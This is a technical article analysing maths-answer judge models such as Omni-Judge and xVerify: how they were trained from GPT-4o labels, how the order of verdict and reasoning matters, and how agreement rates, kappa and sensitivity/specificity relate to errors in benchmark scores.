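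Chen and colleagues next added examples with answers in unfamiliar notation. GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of each maths reference answer. The prompt's examples for π/2 − 2α include "pi/2 - 2alpha" and "0.5 * pi - 2 * alpha", and 2700 can become 2.7 × 10³ or "Two thousand seven hundred". Replacing a reference answer with an equivalent form doesn't change whether a response is correct, so the new example can keep the old label. GPT-4o rewrote the final answers in responses in the same way. This gives the student many more of the cases that seem scarce in Omni-Judge's data. However, GPT-4o may sometimes write a form that isn't equivalent, which makes the label wrong.

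These rewrites, and similar changes to other kinds of question, enlarged the training set to 43,204 examples. Of these, 15,838 were maths and the rest were multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. The maths examples are less varied than their number suggests, because 2,958 of them came from only 46 problems in two small competition sets, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

### Training xVerify

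To build xVerify, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 14 base models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The input contains the question, the response and the reference answer, and the prompt asks for only "Correct" or "Incorrect". Nearly all of the text xVerify has to predict is the verdict, so the training signal is concentrated on that decision, whereas Omni-Judge has to predict a whole report.

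They used QLoRA, which needs much less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. It stores the base model's weights in compressed form and doesn't update them during training. For a weight matrix W, it learns an adjustment BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, and the model uses W + BA (with BA scaled by a constant). The inner dimension of B and A, called the rank, was 8. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

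Training took one epoch, with a peak learning rate of 0.0001. Each GPU processed eight examples between updates. Every base model used these settings, so the results show how well one recipe works at different sizes. Some models might have done better with different settings.

### xVerify's results on maths

Chen and colleagues tested the judges on two sets. The test set has 2,331 maths cases from the same datasets and tested models as the training data. The generalization set has 1,948 cases, all from LiveMathBench, a benchmark in English and Chinese that they kept out of training. Some of its responses come from tested models that had no responses in the training data. Every xVerify model in the table is built on Qwen2.5 except the 8B one, which uses the same base model as Omni-Judge. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label, and the F1 figures appear to be for correct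 responses.

| Judge | Test accuracy | Test F1 | Generalization accuracy | Generalization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 14.46% | 16.78% | 15.97% | 9.91% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 34.58% | 46.09% | 15.40% | 12.71% |
| JudgeLM 13B | 59.46% | 58.39% | 44.87% | 21.61% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 46.03% | 44.82% | 39.99% | 20.31% |
| Auto-J 6B | 65.21% | 40.76% | 74.79% | 10.56% |
| Auto-J 13B | 60.62% | 26.32% | 76.54% | 9.86% |
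| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.35% | 74.20% | 71.46% | 49.08% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 66.92% | 71.99% | 60.27% | 49.48% |
| GPT-4o | 95.80% | 95.27% | 94.76% | 87.91% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 95.88% | 95.41% | 94.71% | 88.34% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 94.64% | 93.74% | 91.94% | 80.00% |
| xVerify 1.5B | 95.75% | 95.10% | 93.12% | 83.58% |
| xVerify 3B | 96.18% | 95.65% | 94.15% | 86.20% |
| xVerify 7B | 96.44% | 95.94% | 94.87% | 87.86% |
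| xVerify 8B (Llama-3.1) | 95.97% | 95.34% | 94.61% | 86.76% |
| xVerify 14B | 96.22% | 95.73% | 95.74% | 90.20% |
| xVerify 32B | 96.31% | 95.88% | 95.59% | 90.09% |

The accuracy and F1 figures together imply that about 44% of the test responses were correct, but only about 20% of the generalization responses. Rejecting every response would therefore give about 80% accuracy on the generalization set, higher than any of the judges trained to assess quality. The smaller share of correct responses also explains much of the fall in F1 between the two sets, because the same number of errors lowers F1 more when fewer responses are correct.

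PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 (the successor to Prometheus) did badly at every size. The test requires right-or-wrong decisions, but Chen and colleagues had PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J rate each response from 1 to 10, and Prometheus 2 score logical reasoning from 1 to 5. Despite this mismatch, the results are a serious reason for caution about using existing quality judges on maths. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, beat all of them, with 86.70% accuracy on the test set and 87.68% on the generalization set.

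The smallest xVerify model gives the clearest evidence that the training data is effective. With 0.5 billion parameters, it was more accurate on both sets than CompassJudger-1 32B, a general-purpose judge 64 times its size, which scored 84.30% and 84.91%. Size matters more on unfamiliar problems. Accuracy on the test set stops improving at 7B, but on the generalization set the 14B model is almost a point better than the 7B, and the 0.5B model is nearly three points worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the larger models overfit the training data, learning some of its peculiarities.

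Asking GPT-4o to reason first barely changed its accuracy on maths but raised the cost of grading the whole test set, including the other question types, from $13.09 to $20.15.

Eight of the 14 xVerify models beat the better of GPT-4o's accuracy scores on the maths test cases. The largest lead, for a 14B model built on Microsoft's Phi-4, was 0.69 percentage points, or 16 cases. On the generalization set, four of the 14 beat GPT-4o, by at most 19 cases. Sampling alone gives GPT-4o's scores a margin of error of nearly one percentage point. The larger xVerify models therefore match GPT-4o on these maths problems and may be slightly better.

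### How a student can do better than its teacher

A student model that copied GPT-4o's verdicts perfectly would be no more accurate than GPT-4o. In practice the copying is inexact, which sometimes lets the student avoid GPT-4o's mistakes. If GPT-4o makes a few random errors, they have little effect, because the student mostly learns the verdict that similar cases usually get. But if GPT-4o regularly rejects correct answers that leave out an obvious condition, the student will learn to reject them too.

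Labelling everything twice is a cheap way to find some of the errors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose GPT-4o gives the wrong verdict on 5% of cases with each prompt, including 3% where it is wrong with both. The two verdicts will differ on 4% of cases. If people correct only those, the error rate in the labels falls from 5% to 3%, because cases where both prompts led to the same wrong verdict don't show up as disagreements.

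People also labelled the harder maths, so they could correct GPT-4o there even when it had been wrong twice. The student model then trains on labels more accurate than GPT-4o's own, and if it learns them well enough, it can make fewer errors than GPT-4o on new cases.

xVerify could also have learned the annotators' conventions from the human labels in its training set. The annotators' rules cover cut-off responses and correct answers that turn up by accident, but the prompt for GPT-4o as a judge doesn't mention either. The test labels followed the same rules, so some of xVerify's advantage may come from knowing how the annotators handled such cases, not from being better at comparing expressions. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a student trained only on GPT-4o's labels, so the effect of the human corrections is unknown.

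Correcting GPT-4o's labels would probably have helped Omni-Judge less. GPT-4o matched the human graders on 98 of 100 Omni-MATH responses, so there were few errors to correct, while Omni-Judge disagrees with GPT-4o in almost 9% of cases. Most of Omni-Judge's errors must therefore come from imitating GPT-4o imperfectly. A better base model or more examples of difficult comparisons would address these errors more directly.

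### OpenAI's terms of use

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, but allow classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute to third parties. OpenAI kept both rules in its services agreement of May 2025. Anyone can download Omni-Judge and xVerify, so the exception for classifiers doesn't cover them. Whether they comply depends on whether a maths judge counts as a competing model.

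## What the judge's written reasons do

Omni-Judge learned from GPT-4o to report the extracted answer first, then the verdict, then the justification. In both models' reports, the justification cannot influence the verdict, because each token can depend only on the input and the tokens before it.

Let x be the input, a the extracted answer, v the verdict and j the justification. The probability of a whole report is then

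p(a, v, j | x) = p(a | x) · p(v | x, a) · p(j | x, a, v)

The verdict's term includes the extracted answer a but not the justification j, so the extracted answer can affect the verdict. For example, if Omni-Judge copies an intermediate value from the response, it will probably compare that value with the reference. The justification depends on everything before it, so it can't change the extracted answer or the verdict.

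*Omni-Judge* gives its verdict before its justification, and the sample code on its model card always picks the most probable token, so stopping the model straight after the verdict would not change the verdict. A team that wants only scores could avoid generating most of the output this way, provided its parser accepts a report with no justification. Putting the verdict first also protects it from the card's 300-token limit, since a report that runs too long loses only the end of its justification. A judge that reasons first may run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. *SLMJury* excluded three reasoning models from its test of ten-token verdicts because they used all ten tokens on reasoning.

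### The cone problem

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH by hand and graded five newer models on it with both Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The two judges disagreed about a problem involving a conical flask that contains some water. The water is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it is upside down. The problem asks for the height of the cone.

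Cones of the same shape have volumes proportional to the cubes of their heights. In the upside-down flask, the water forms a cone of height 2, so its volume is proportional to 2³ = 8. If the flask has height h, the water in the upright flask fills everything except an empty cone of height h − 1 at the top, so h³ − (h − 1)³ = 8. This simplifies to 3h² − 3h − 7 = 0, and the positive solution is h = (3 + √93)/6, or about 2.11 inches.

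GPT-5 gave this answer. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number because 1/2 = 3/6. Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer FALSE, citing "a mistake in handling the formula or equations", and added that a correct solution would use similar triangles or the properties of inverted cones. GPT-5's printed response contains only the final answer, because GPT-5 did its working in hidden tokens that Omni-Judge never received. Omni-Judge therefore had no equations to find a mistake in.

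The training data probably explains this invention. When GPT-4o rejected a response, its justification usually described what had gone wrong, as in the worked case with the answer 216. After writing FALSE, Omni-Judge therefore writes the kind of text that normally follows FALSE. If that explanation is unsound, the report has no later field for correcting the verdict.

GPT-5 mini accepted the answer, and its reason was the necessary algebra: 1/2 + √93/6 = 3/6 + √93/6 = (3 + √93)/6. Ballon and colleagues had it write the extracted answer, then the reasoning, then the verdict, so the verdict could depend on the algebra. Writing out the middle step makes the comparison much easier. Omni-Judge has to do the same conversion internally before it writes the verdict.

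The two judges differ in more than the order of their fields. GPT-5 mini is a newer and stronger model, and it can reason privately before it fills in any field, so it might have accepted the answer even in Omni-Judge's format.

### Reading justifications to find errors

A justification that had no effect on the verdict can still help a person checking grades. In the cone case, the justification quotes both expressions but gives no mathematical difference between them, which is a good reason to check the grade.

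In another, more specific justification, Omni-Judge objected that the response used a rounding function and the reference answer didn't. The reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) over i from 1 to n, and the response simplifies it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal. For n = 4, for example, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounds up to 7. Omni-Judge's objection, which it gave for rejecting the response, suggests that it compared how the formulas looked, although an explanation written afterwards is only weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

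Written reasons can also show that a judge reached a correct verdict through a bad argument. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave an infinite family that includes these and others, such as (9, 2), where 17 divides 85. Omni-Judge accepted the response because the four reference pairs belong to the family. That argument is wrong, since an answer can contain the reference answer without being equivalent to it. The verdict was still correct because the reference was incomplete and GPT-5 was right.

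GPT-5 mini rejected the same response, following its instructions to trust the reference. It gave (9, 2) as one of the extra pairs in its reason. Checking that pair shows that the reference is incomplete, which makes this reason more useful even though the verdict was wrong.

Some reasons point to faults in the benchmark. One geometry problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that Omni-MATH doesn't include, and GPT-5 responded by asking for the figure. Omni-Judge recorded the answer as "Not Available/Incomplete" and gave the verdict FALSE, but its justification mentions the missing figure. Searching the justifications for similar remarks could find broken problems where the responses were scored as ordinary wrong answers.

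A person can usually spot a wrong extraction from the first field alone. If a response calculates 12 on the way to a final answer of 7 and the field contains 12, they can see the error without solving the problem. The justification may confirm that the judge compared the wrong number. This helps with only a small share of Omni-Judge's errors. Ballon and colleagues checked 100 disagreements and attributed only two of Omni-Judge's errors in them to extraction.

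### Justifications as training signal

Training on justifications may have improved Omni-Judge's verdicts, even though the justifications it writes when grading can't. To predict a justification that contrasts 9216 with 6156, the model has to represent both numbers and their mismatch. The same parameters produce the verdict, so learning to write justifications could make it more accurate.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this effect on multiple-choice commonsense questions. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, write reasons for the correct answers. They then trained three small models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) to give the answer alone, the reason and then the answer, or the answer and then the reason. They repeated the training with the words of each reason shuffled. The table averages their results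 over the three models and three datasets.

| What the student learned to write | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% | – |
| Reason, then answer | 69.9% | 32.7% |
| Answer, then reason | 73.2% | 72.0% |

Putting the reason last gave the best result for every model on every dataset. Because the answer comes first, the student model doesn't need to write the reason when grading.

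When the reason comes after the answer, shuffling it barely matters, so the benefit can't come mainly from learning a logical argument. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words connecting the question to the answer helped about as much as the complete reason. Shuffling does severe damage when the reason comes first, because the student has to write nonsense before it answers.

Omni-Judge uses the format that did best in this experiment. If the result carries over to judges, GPT-4o's justifications could have helped by including the expressions that matter, even where the explanation was poor. It may not carry over, because the experiment used commonsense questions, which are very different from mathematical comparisons, and its students had at most about 2 billion parameters. Much of a typical Omni-Judge justification is also stock phrases that add little to the verdict.

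How much Omni-Judge gained from imitating GPT-4o's justifications has not been measured. A direct test would be to train the same judge on the same cases with and without justifications, but Gao and colleagues trained only on whole reports, and Chen and colleagues only on verdicts. Comparing Omni-Judge with xVerify 8B wouldn't isolate the effect of the justifications, because the two judges also differ in their training cases and in who labelled them.

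### Verdicts without reasons

xVerify avoids the question of order by giving no reason. Its prompt ends with the word "Judgement:", and the model only has to add "Correct" or "Incorrect".

xVerify 8B took 62 seconds to grade 200 maths responses. JudgeLM 7B, which is prompted to give a score and then an explanation, took 469 seconds. Auto-J 6B, which writes a critique before its rating, took 1,803 seconds. All three ran on the same type of GPU and are similar in size, so most of the difference probably comes from how much text they write.

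xVerify's training still benefited from reasoning, because GPT-4o had worked step by step to reach many of the verdicts that xVerify learned to give immediately. Omni-Judge's training did not, because its teacher gave the verdict before its reasons.

GPT-4o itself graded maths answers almost no better when it reasoned first. Chen and colleagues used the same grading rules in the prompts with and without reasoning, and the two prompts also gave similar results for all question types, including multiple choice and classification.

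| | Verdict alone | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Test set accuracy | 96.39% | 96.95% |
| Generalization set accuracy | 96.18% | 95.92% |
| Cost of grading the test set | $13.09 | $20.15 |

On the 6,122 test responses, reasoning produced about 34 more correct verdicts for an extra $7.06, or about 21 cents each. Only about two of the 34 were on maths problems. On the generalization set, it produced about 17 fewer correct verdicts. Most of these comparisons may have been easy enough for a large model to make without written reasoning, so the results don't show whether a smaller model would gain more.

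### Reasoning first in small judges

*SLMJury* (June 2026) tested 13 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on both quick and reasoned verdicts. For a quick verdict, the judge was prompted for a single word and limited to ten tokens. For a reasoned verdict, it could write up to 8,192 tokens before deciding. None of the models had special training as a judge. They graded solutions by Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on eight datasets, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each format.

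On average across the three maths datasets, quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for eight of the 13 judges. On general questions, such as choosing the most plausible end to a story, reasoned verdicts were better for eight of the 13. The table shows results on MATH, the hardest of the three maths datasets to solve.

| Judge | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
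| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.78% | 58.55% | +15.77 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.48% | 81.08% | +15.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.46% | 84.36% | +8.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.68% | 90.32% | +6.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.41% | 89.08% | +4.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.13% | 89.44% | −1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.29% | 79.52% | −11.77 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 92.12% | 91.89% | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.12% | 90.87% | −2.25 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 93.33% | 90.85% | −2.48 |
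| Qwen3-4B | 93.80% | 92.66% | −1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.01% | 93.22% | −0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.13% | 93.48% | −0.65 |

*SLMJury* attributes the effect of reasoning to the type of task rather than the model's ability. On MATH, however, ability seems to matter a lot. All five judges with quick accuracy below 85% improved when they reasoned, and all eight above 91% got worse. A weak judge may need to write out a comparison that a stronger one can make without doing so, while the stronger one gains little from the extra steps and has more chances to introduce an error.

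Llama-3.1-8B, Omni-Judge's base model, is in the second group. It also lost 1.1 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on GSM-Plus, the other two maths sets. These results give no reason to think that Omni-Judge would do better if it wrote its explanation before its judgement.

These results may understate the value of reasoning on difficult comparisons, though. A program scored the judges' verdicts by comparing each final answer with the reference. If it missed an unusual equivalent form, it would mark a judge wrong for correctly working out the equivalence. On the maths sets, the judges also received a full worked solution as the reference, whereas Omni-Judge usually gets just an answer.

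Reasoning can also change how much a judge's accuracy depends on the wording of its prompt. *SLMJury* added six system prompts, including one telling the judge to be strict and one telling it to be lenient. Phi-4-mini's overall accuracy varied across the six by 1.06 points with quick verdicts and by 11.74 points with reasoned ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning narrowed the range from 10.49 points to 6.15.

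*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. It compared verdicts with and without reasoning on two existing tests for judges, including VerifyBench-Hard, which deliberately contains difficult cases, and found that reasoning consistently improved accuracy. This fits with the results from *SLMJury* if reasoning helps mainly when equivalence is hard to see. Most answers in school maths are plain numbers, so a judge often has nothing to work out.

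They then trained judges with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to reason briefly before deciding. In the first stage, the judges imitated short explanations from larger models. In the second, they learned by reinforcement: the judge writes several reports on the same case, and training favours the ones with higher rewards. The reward depends on whether the verdict is right, with a penalty for excessive length. For report i with reward Rᵢ, the training signal is

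Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the reports on that case. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and three of four reports are correct. Each correct report gets a signal of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training therefore makes lines of reasoning that end in the right verdict more likely. Omni-Judge's training had no such pressure, because it rewarded a justification only for resembling GPT-4o's.

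Zheng and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter judge on 2,500 science and maths cases, selected partly because five language models had disagreed about them. On the 500 maths cases, the judge was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-5 and 72.8% for xVerify 8B. Across all subjects, it wrote an average of 491 tokens per case, while xVerify wrote one.

The 15-point lead over xVerify is too large to be chance, but it may not all come from reasoning. The new judge, unlike xVerify, was trained on data from the same collection process as the test. Qwen3-8B, a general model, reasoned for an average of 1,033 tokens but scored only 75.0% on the maths cases. Reasoning without suitable training therefore did little better than xVerify's one-word answers.

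Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, combined both formats in a pair of judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B. They collected 2.5 million cases covering five kinds of grading, including comparison with a reference answer. In each round of training, the current model wrote four reports per case, each with an explanation and a verdict. They randomly chose one report with the correct verdict, or discarded the case if there was none. They then trained the model on the chosen reports and repeated the process with new cases.

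Xu and colleagues removed the explanation from 40% of the training examples for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B, leaving only the verdict to predict. This addresses a weakness of Omni-Judge's training, in which the verdict is a tiny part of the text to predict. It also lets users choose whether the trained judge gives an explanation. They compared verdicts with and without explanations on choosing the better of two responses and on finding the first error in a maths solution.

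| Judge | Better of two responses | First error in a solution |
|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B, with explanation | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| FARE-8B, verdict only | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| FARE-20B, with explanation | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| FARE-20B, verdict only | 72.1 | 73.3 |

FARE-8B did slightly better without explanations. FARE-20B scored 11 points lower at finding errors without them, but the verdict-only format also removed the hidden reasoning that its base model, gpt-oss-20B, had learned to do before answering. A model that relies on such reasoning may still need it, even after training on many verdicts without explanations.

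Omni-Judge does neither of these tasks. On VerifyBench-Hard, which tests reference comparison, FARE-8B scored 78.4% with explanations and GPT-4o scored 72.6%, but Xu and colleagues report no verdict-only score for that test. They also varied the share of verdict-only training examples, but only from 30% to 70%, so this experiment doesn't show how a judge would do if it had never learned to explain its verdicts.

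## Measuring agreement with GPT-4o and with human graders

Omni-Judge gave the same verdict as GPT-4o on 91.26% of 3,569 test cases, and matched human graders on 86 of 100. These figures alone don't show how far a model's score under Omni-Judge is from its true score, because that also depends on whether Omni-Judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, and on how many of the tested model's answers are correct.

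### Agreement on eight tested models

Gao and colleagues report agreement separately for each tested model. The 95% intervals below use the response counts that the published percentages imply.

| Tested model | Supplied training data | Agreement with GPT-4o | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 82.19% | 78.2–85.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Yes | 94.01% | 91.4–95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 90.69% | 87.7–93.0% |
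| o1-preview | Yes | 91.28% | 88.3–93.6% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 91.78% | 88.9–94.0% |
| Mathstral-7B | No | 95.79% | 93.5–97.3% |
| NuminaMath-72B | No | 90.44% | 87.4–92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | No | 93.30% | 90.6–95.3% |
| All eight | – | 91.26% | 90.3–92.1% |

The overall interval is probably a little too narrow, because the eight sets of responses seem to cover many of the same problems, and a reference answer that is hard to compare with one response is often hard to compare with others. The parsing rates on the *Omni-Judge* card imply that only two reports were badly formatted, so bad formatting explains almost none of the disagreement.

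Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o on 93.2% of responses from the three models that supplied no training data, compared with 90.1% for the five that did, or 91.9% for those five if Llama-3.1-70B is excluded. It therefore hasn't just memorised how those five models write. This is a fairly easy test, though, because all eight models date from 2024 and one of the three, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, is a larger version of a model that supplied data.

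Llama-3.1-70B is the outlier, with 75 disagreements in 421 responses. The version of the judge built on Llama-3-8B also had its lowest agreement on this model, at 77.67%, so an unlucky training run probably isn't the cause. The paper doesn't discuss this result, but GPT-4o may have graded these responses less consistently, or their format may be unusual.

Gao and colleagues also ranked the eight models by their scores under each judge, and the two rankings were identical. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants a leaderboard, but rankings can match even when many verdicts are wrong. For any tested model, the scores from two judges can differ by at most the share of responses on which the judges disagree. That limit is 4.2 points for Mathstral-7B and 17.8 points for Llama-3.1-70B. On the full benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B is 1.6 points behind DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 5.0 points ahead of Mathstral-7B.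 It ranked between them under both judges, so the judges' 75 disagreements about its responses probably went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

Even a crude judge can rank models well. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared the verdicts of 13 judges with those of people on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One judge was a program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer. Its individual verdicts were mediocre, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human one, because it marked all the models down by a similar amount.

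### Agreement with people

Omni-Judge's 86% comes from the same 100 human-graded responses on which GPT-4o scored 98%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%. The sample is small but enough to show that Omni-Judge is worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o was right and Omni-Judge wrong on at least 12 responses, and the reverse happened on at most two, a split that would rarely arise by chance.

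The other two agreement rates imply a range to compare with the 86%. Suppose GPT-4o is wrong on 2% of cases and Omni-Judge differs from it on 9%. There are only two possible verdicts, so Omni-Judge is right whenever it differs from a wrong GPT-4o verdict. If all of GPT-4o's errors are among the 9%, Omni-Judge is wrong on the remaining 7% and agrees with people on 93% of cases. If none of them are, Omni-Judge is wrong on both the 2% and the 9%, and agrees with people on 89%. If all the rates were measured on the same cases, its agreement with people would therefore be between 89% and 93%.

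The observed 86% is below this range. It implies that Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 84 to 88 of the 100 responses in this sample.

Chance could explain the shortfall. If Omni-Judge's true agreement with people were 89%, a sample of 100 would give 86 or fewer matches about 20% of the time. If it were 91%, that would happen about 6% of the time.

The sample may also have been harder than the test set. Gao and colleagues chose it to represent every level of difficulty, which could have given the hardest problems a larger share than they have in the test set. Ballon and colleagues later found that Omni-Judge's scores differed most from a stronger judge's on the hardest problems. The choice of tested models is a less likely explanation, because two of the three, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, have above-average agreement in the table. The third, GPT-4o, isn't in the table.

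A true rate of about 89% would fit all three figures. But the human check alone can't rule out 80%, which would mean twice as many errors as 90%.

### Base rates and Cohen's kappa

A judge can get a high agreement rate without comparing any answers. The eight tested models solved 35% of Omni-MATH on average, so a judge that always answered FALSE would agree with GPT-4o about 65% of the time. For Mathstral-7B, which solved 19%, it would agree 81% of the time.

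Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two graders, takes account of this. It is defined as

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected if each grader gave TRUE at its usual rate but without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both graders accept the same share b of answers, they both say TRUE by chance with probability b² and both say FALSE with probability (1 − b)², so E = b² + (1 − b)². For b = 0.35, E is 0.545, and Omni-Judge's overall kappa is (0.9126 − 0.545) / 0.455, or about 0.81.

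The kappas below are estimates because b comes from each model's score on the full benchmark, not from the test cases, and because Omni-Judge is assumed to have accepted as many answers as GPT-4o did.

| Tested model | Accepted by GPT-4o | Agreement if always FALSE | Omni-Judge's agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 19.1% | 80.9% | 95.8% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 75.8% | 82.2% | 0.51 |
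| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 94.0% | 0.84 |
| NuminaMath-72B | 28.5% | 71.6% | 90.4% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.2% | 66.8% | 90.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 36.2% | 63.8% | 93.3% | 0.85 |
| o1-preview | 52.6% | 47.5% | 91.3% | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 60.5% | 39.5% | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| All eight | 35.0% | 65.0% | 91.3% | 0.81 |

The result for Llama-3.1-70B looks much worse when compared with the always-FALSE judge, which Omni-Judge beat by only six points on this model. If Omni-Judge and GPT-4o each accepted the same number of answers that the other rejected, Omni-Judge accepted only about 63% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted.

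The three models that supplied no training data have an average kappa of 0.83, and the other five average 0.82 once Llama-3.1-70B is left out. The three models' slight lead in raw agreement therefore came mostly from giving more wrong answers, which are easier for Omni-Judge to grade.

The same calculation applies to the human check, where about 31% of the responses were probably correct. It gives a kappa of about 0.67 for Omni-Judge's 86% agreement, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.93 between the two human grades. The gap between Omni-Judge and GPT-4o is therefore wider in kappa than in raw agreement.

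Thakur and colleagues used Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa and equals it when both graders accept the same share of answers. Judges with a pi above 0.8 gave scores within five points of the human scores, but some judges with more than 90% raw agreement were off by more than ten points. A judge that disagrees with humans on less than 10% of a model's answers can't be off by more than ten points on that model's score. The 90% must therefore be an average over several tested models, which can hide a case like Llama-3.1-70B.

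### From wrong verdicts to wrong scores

Two numbers describe a judge's errors: s, the share of correct answers it accepts, and c, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Statisticians call them sensitivity and specificity. If a tested model's true accuracy is p, the judge accepts a share s of its correct answers, which adds ps to the measured score. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − c of the wrong answers, which adds (1 − p)(1 − c). The measured accuracy m is therefore

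m = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Gao and colleagues don't report s and c for Omni-Judge, but s = 0.88 and c = 0.93 are reasonable assumptions. At p = 0.35, they reproduce its overall agreement (0.35 × 0.88 + 0.65 × 0.93 = 0.9125) and split the disagreements about evenly between the two directions. With these values, the formula gives the following scores.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Error (points) |
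|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1% | +5.1 |
| 30% | 31.3% | +1.3 |
| 60% | 55.6% | −4.4 |
| 90% | 79.9% | −10.1 |
| 100% | 88.0% | −12.0 |

A weak model's score comes out too high because the judge mistakenly accepts some of its many wrong answers. A strong model's score comes out too low because the judge rejects some of its correct ones. The two effects cancel when the model's true accuracy is p = (1 − c) / ((1 − s) + (1 − c)), as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the assumed values, this is 36.8%, very close to the average accuracy of the eight models used to test Omni-Judge. The test was therefore done where the judge's errors distort the average score least.

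Measured differences between models also shrink. If s and c are the same for two models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1, which is 0.81 here, so a true lead of five points is measured as about four. The ranking stays the same, but random error can more easily hide the smaller gap.

Other values of s and c fit the 91% agreement equally well but would give strong models very different scores. If all of Omni-Judge's disagreements were false rejections, s would be 0.75 and c would be 1, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 67.5%. If they were all false acceptances, s would be 1 and c about 0.87, and the same model would score 91.3%.

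Some real judges err in only one direction. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, a 2025 paper on training models to use tools, includes a manual check of 100 verdicts from each of three judges on school maths problems. Gemma-2-27b had a 15% false-acceptance rate and no false rejections, while GPT-4o had a 10% false-rejection rate and no false acceptances. Every error involved units. The two judges would give quite different scores to the same model, even though Gemma-2-27b consistently agreed about which models were better.

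Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on how many answers are correct. With s = 0.88 and c = 0.93, kappa is 0.81 for a model that gets 35% of answers right, but 0.66 for one that gets 10% right and 0.56 for one that gets 90% right, although the judge's ability to recognise each kind of answer hasn't changed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend comparing judges by the average of s and c, which doesn't change with the base rate. In their safety-testing example, 8.3% of responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second had higher raw accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most responses were acceptable. But the first had higher balanced accuracy and would preserve more of the difference between two models' violation rates.

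### Correcting a measured score

If s and c are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The correction turns a measured score of 79.9% into (0.799 + 0.93 − 1) / 0.81 = 0.90, the true value. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

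Lee and colleagues assume for this correction that s + c is greater than 1. When s + c equals 1, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires only that s + c does not equal 1. When s + c is only slightly above 1, small errors in m, s or c cause large errors in p.

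The correction can also fail when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For films, specificity was estimated from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The formula gives a negative result whenever the measured rate is lower than the estimated false-acceptance rate.

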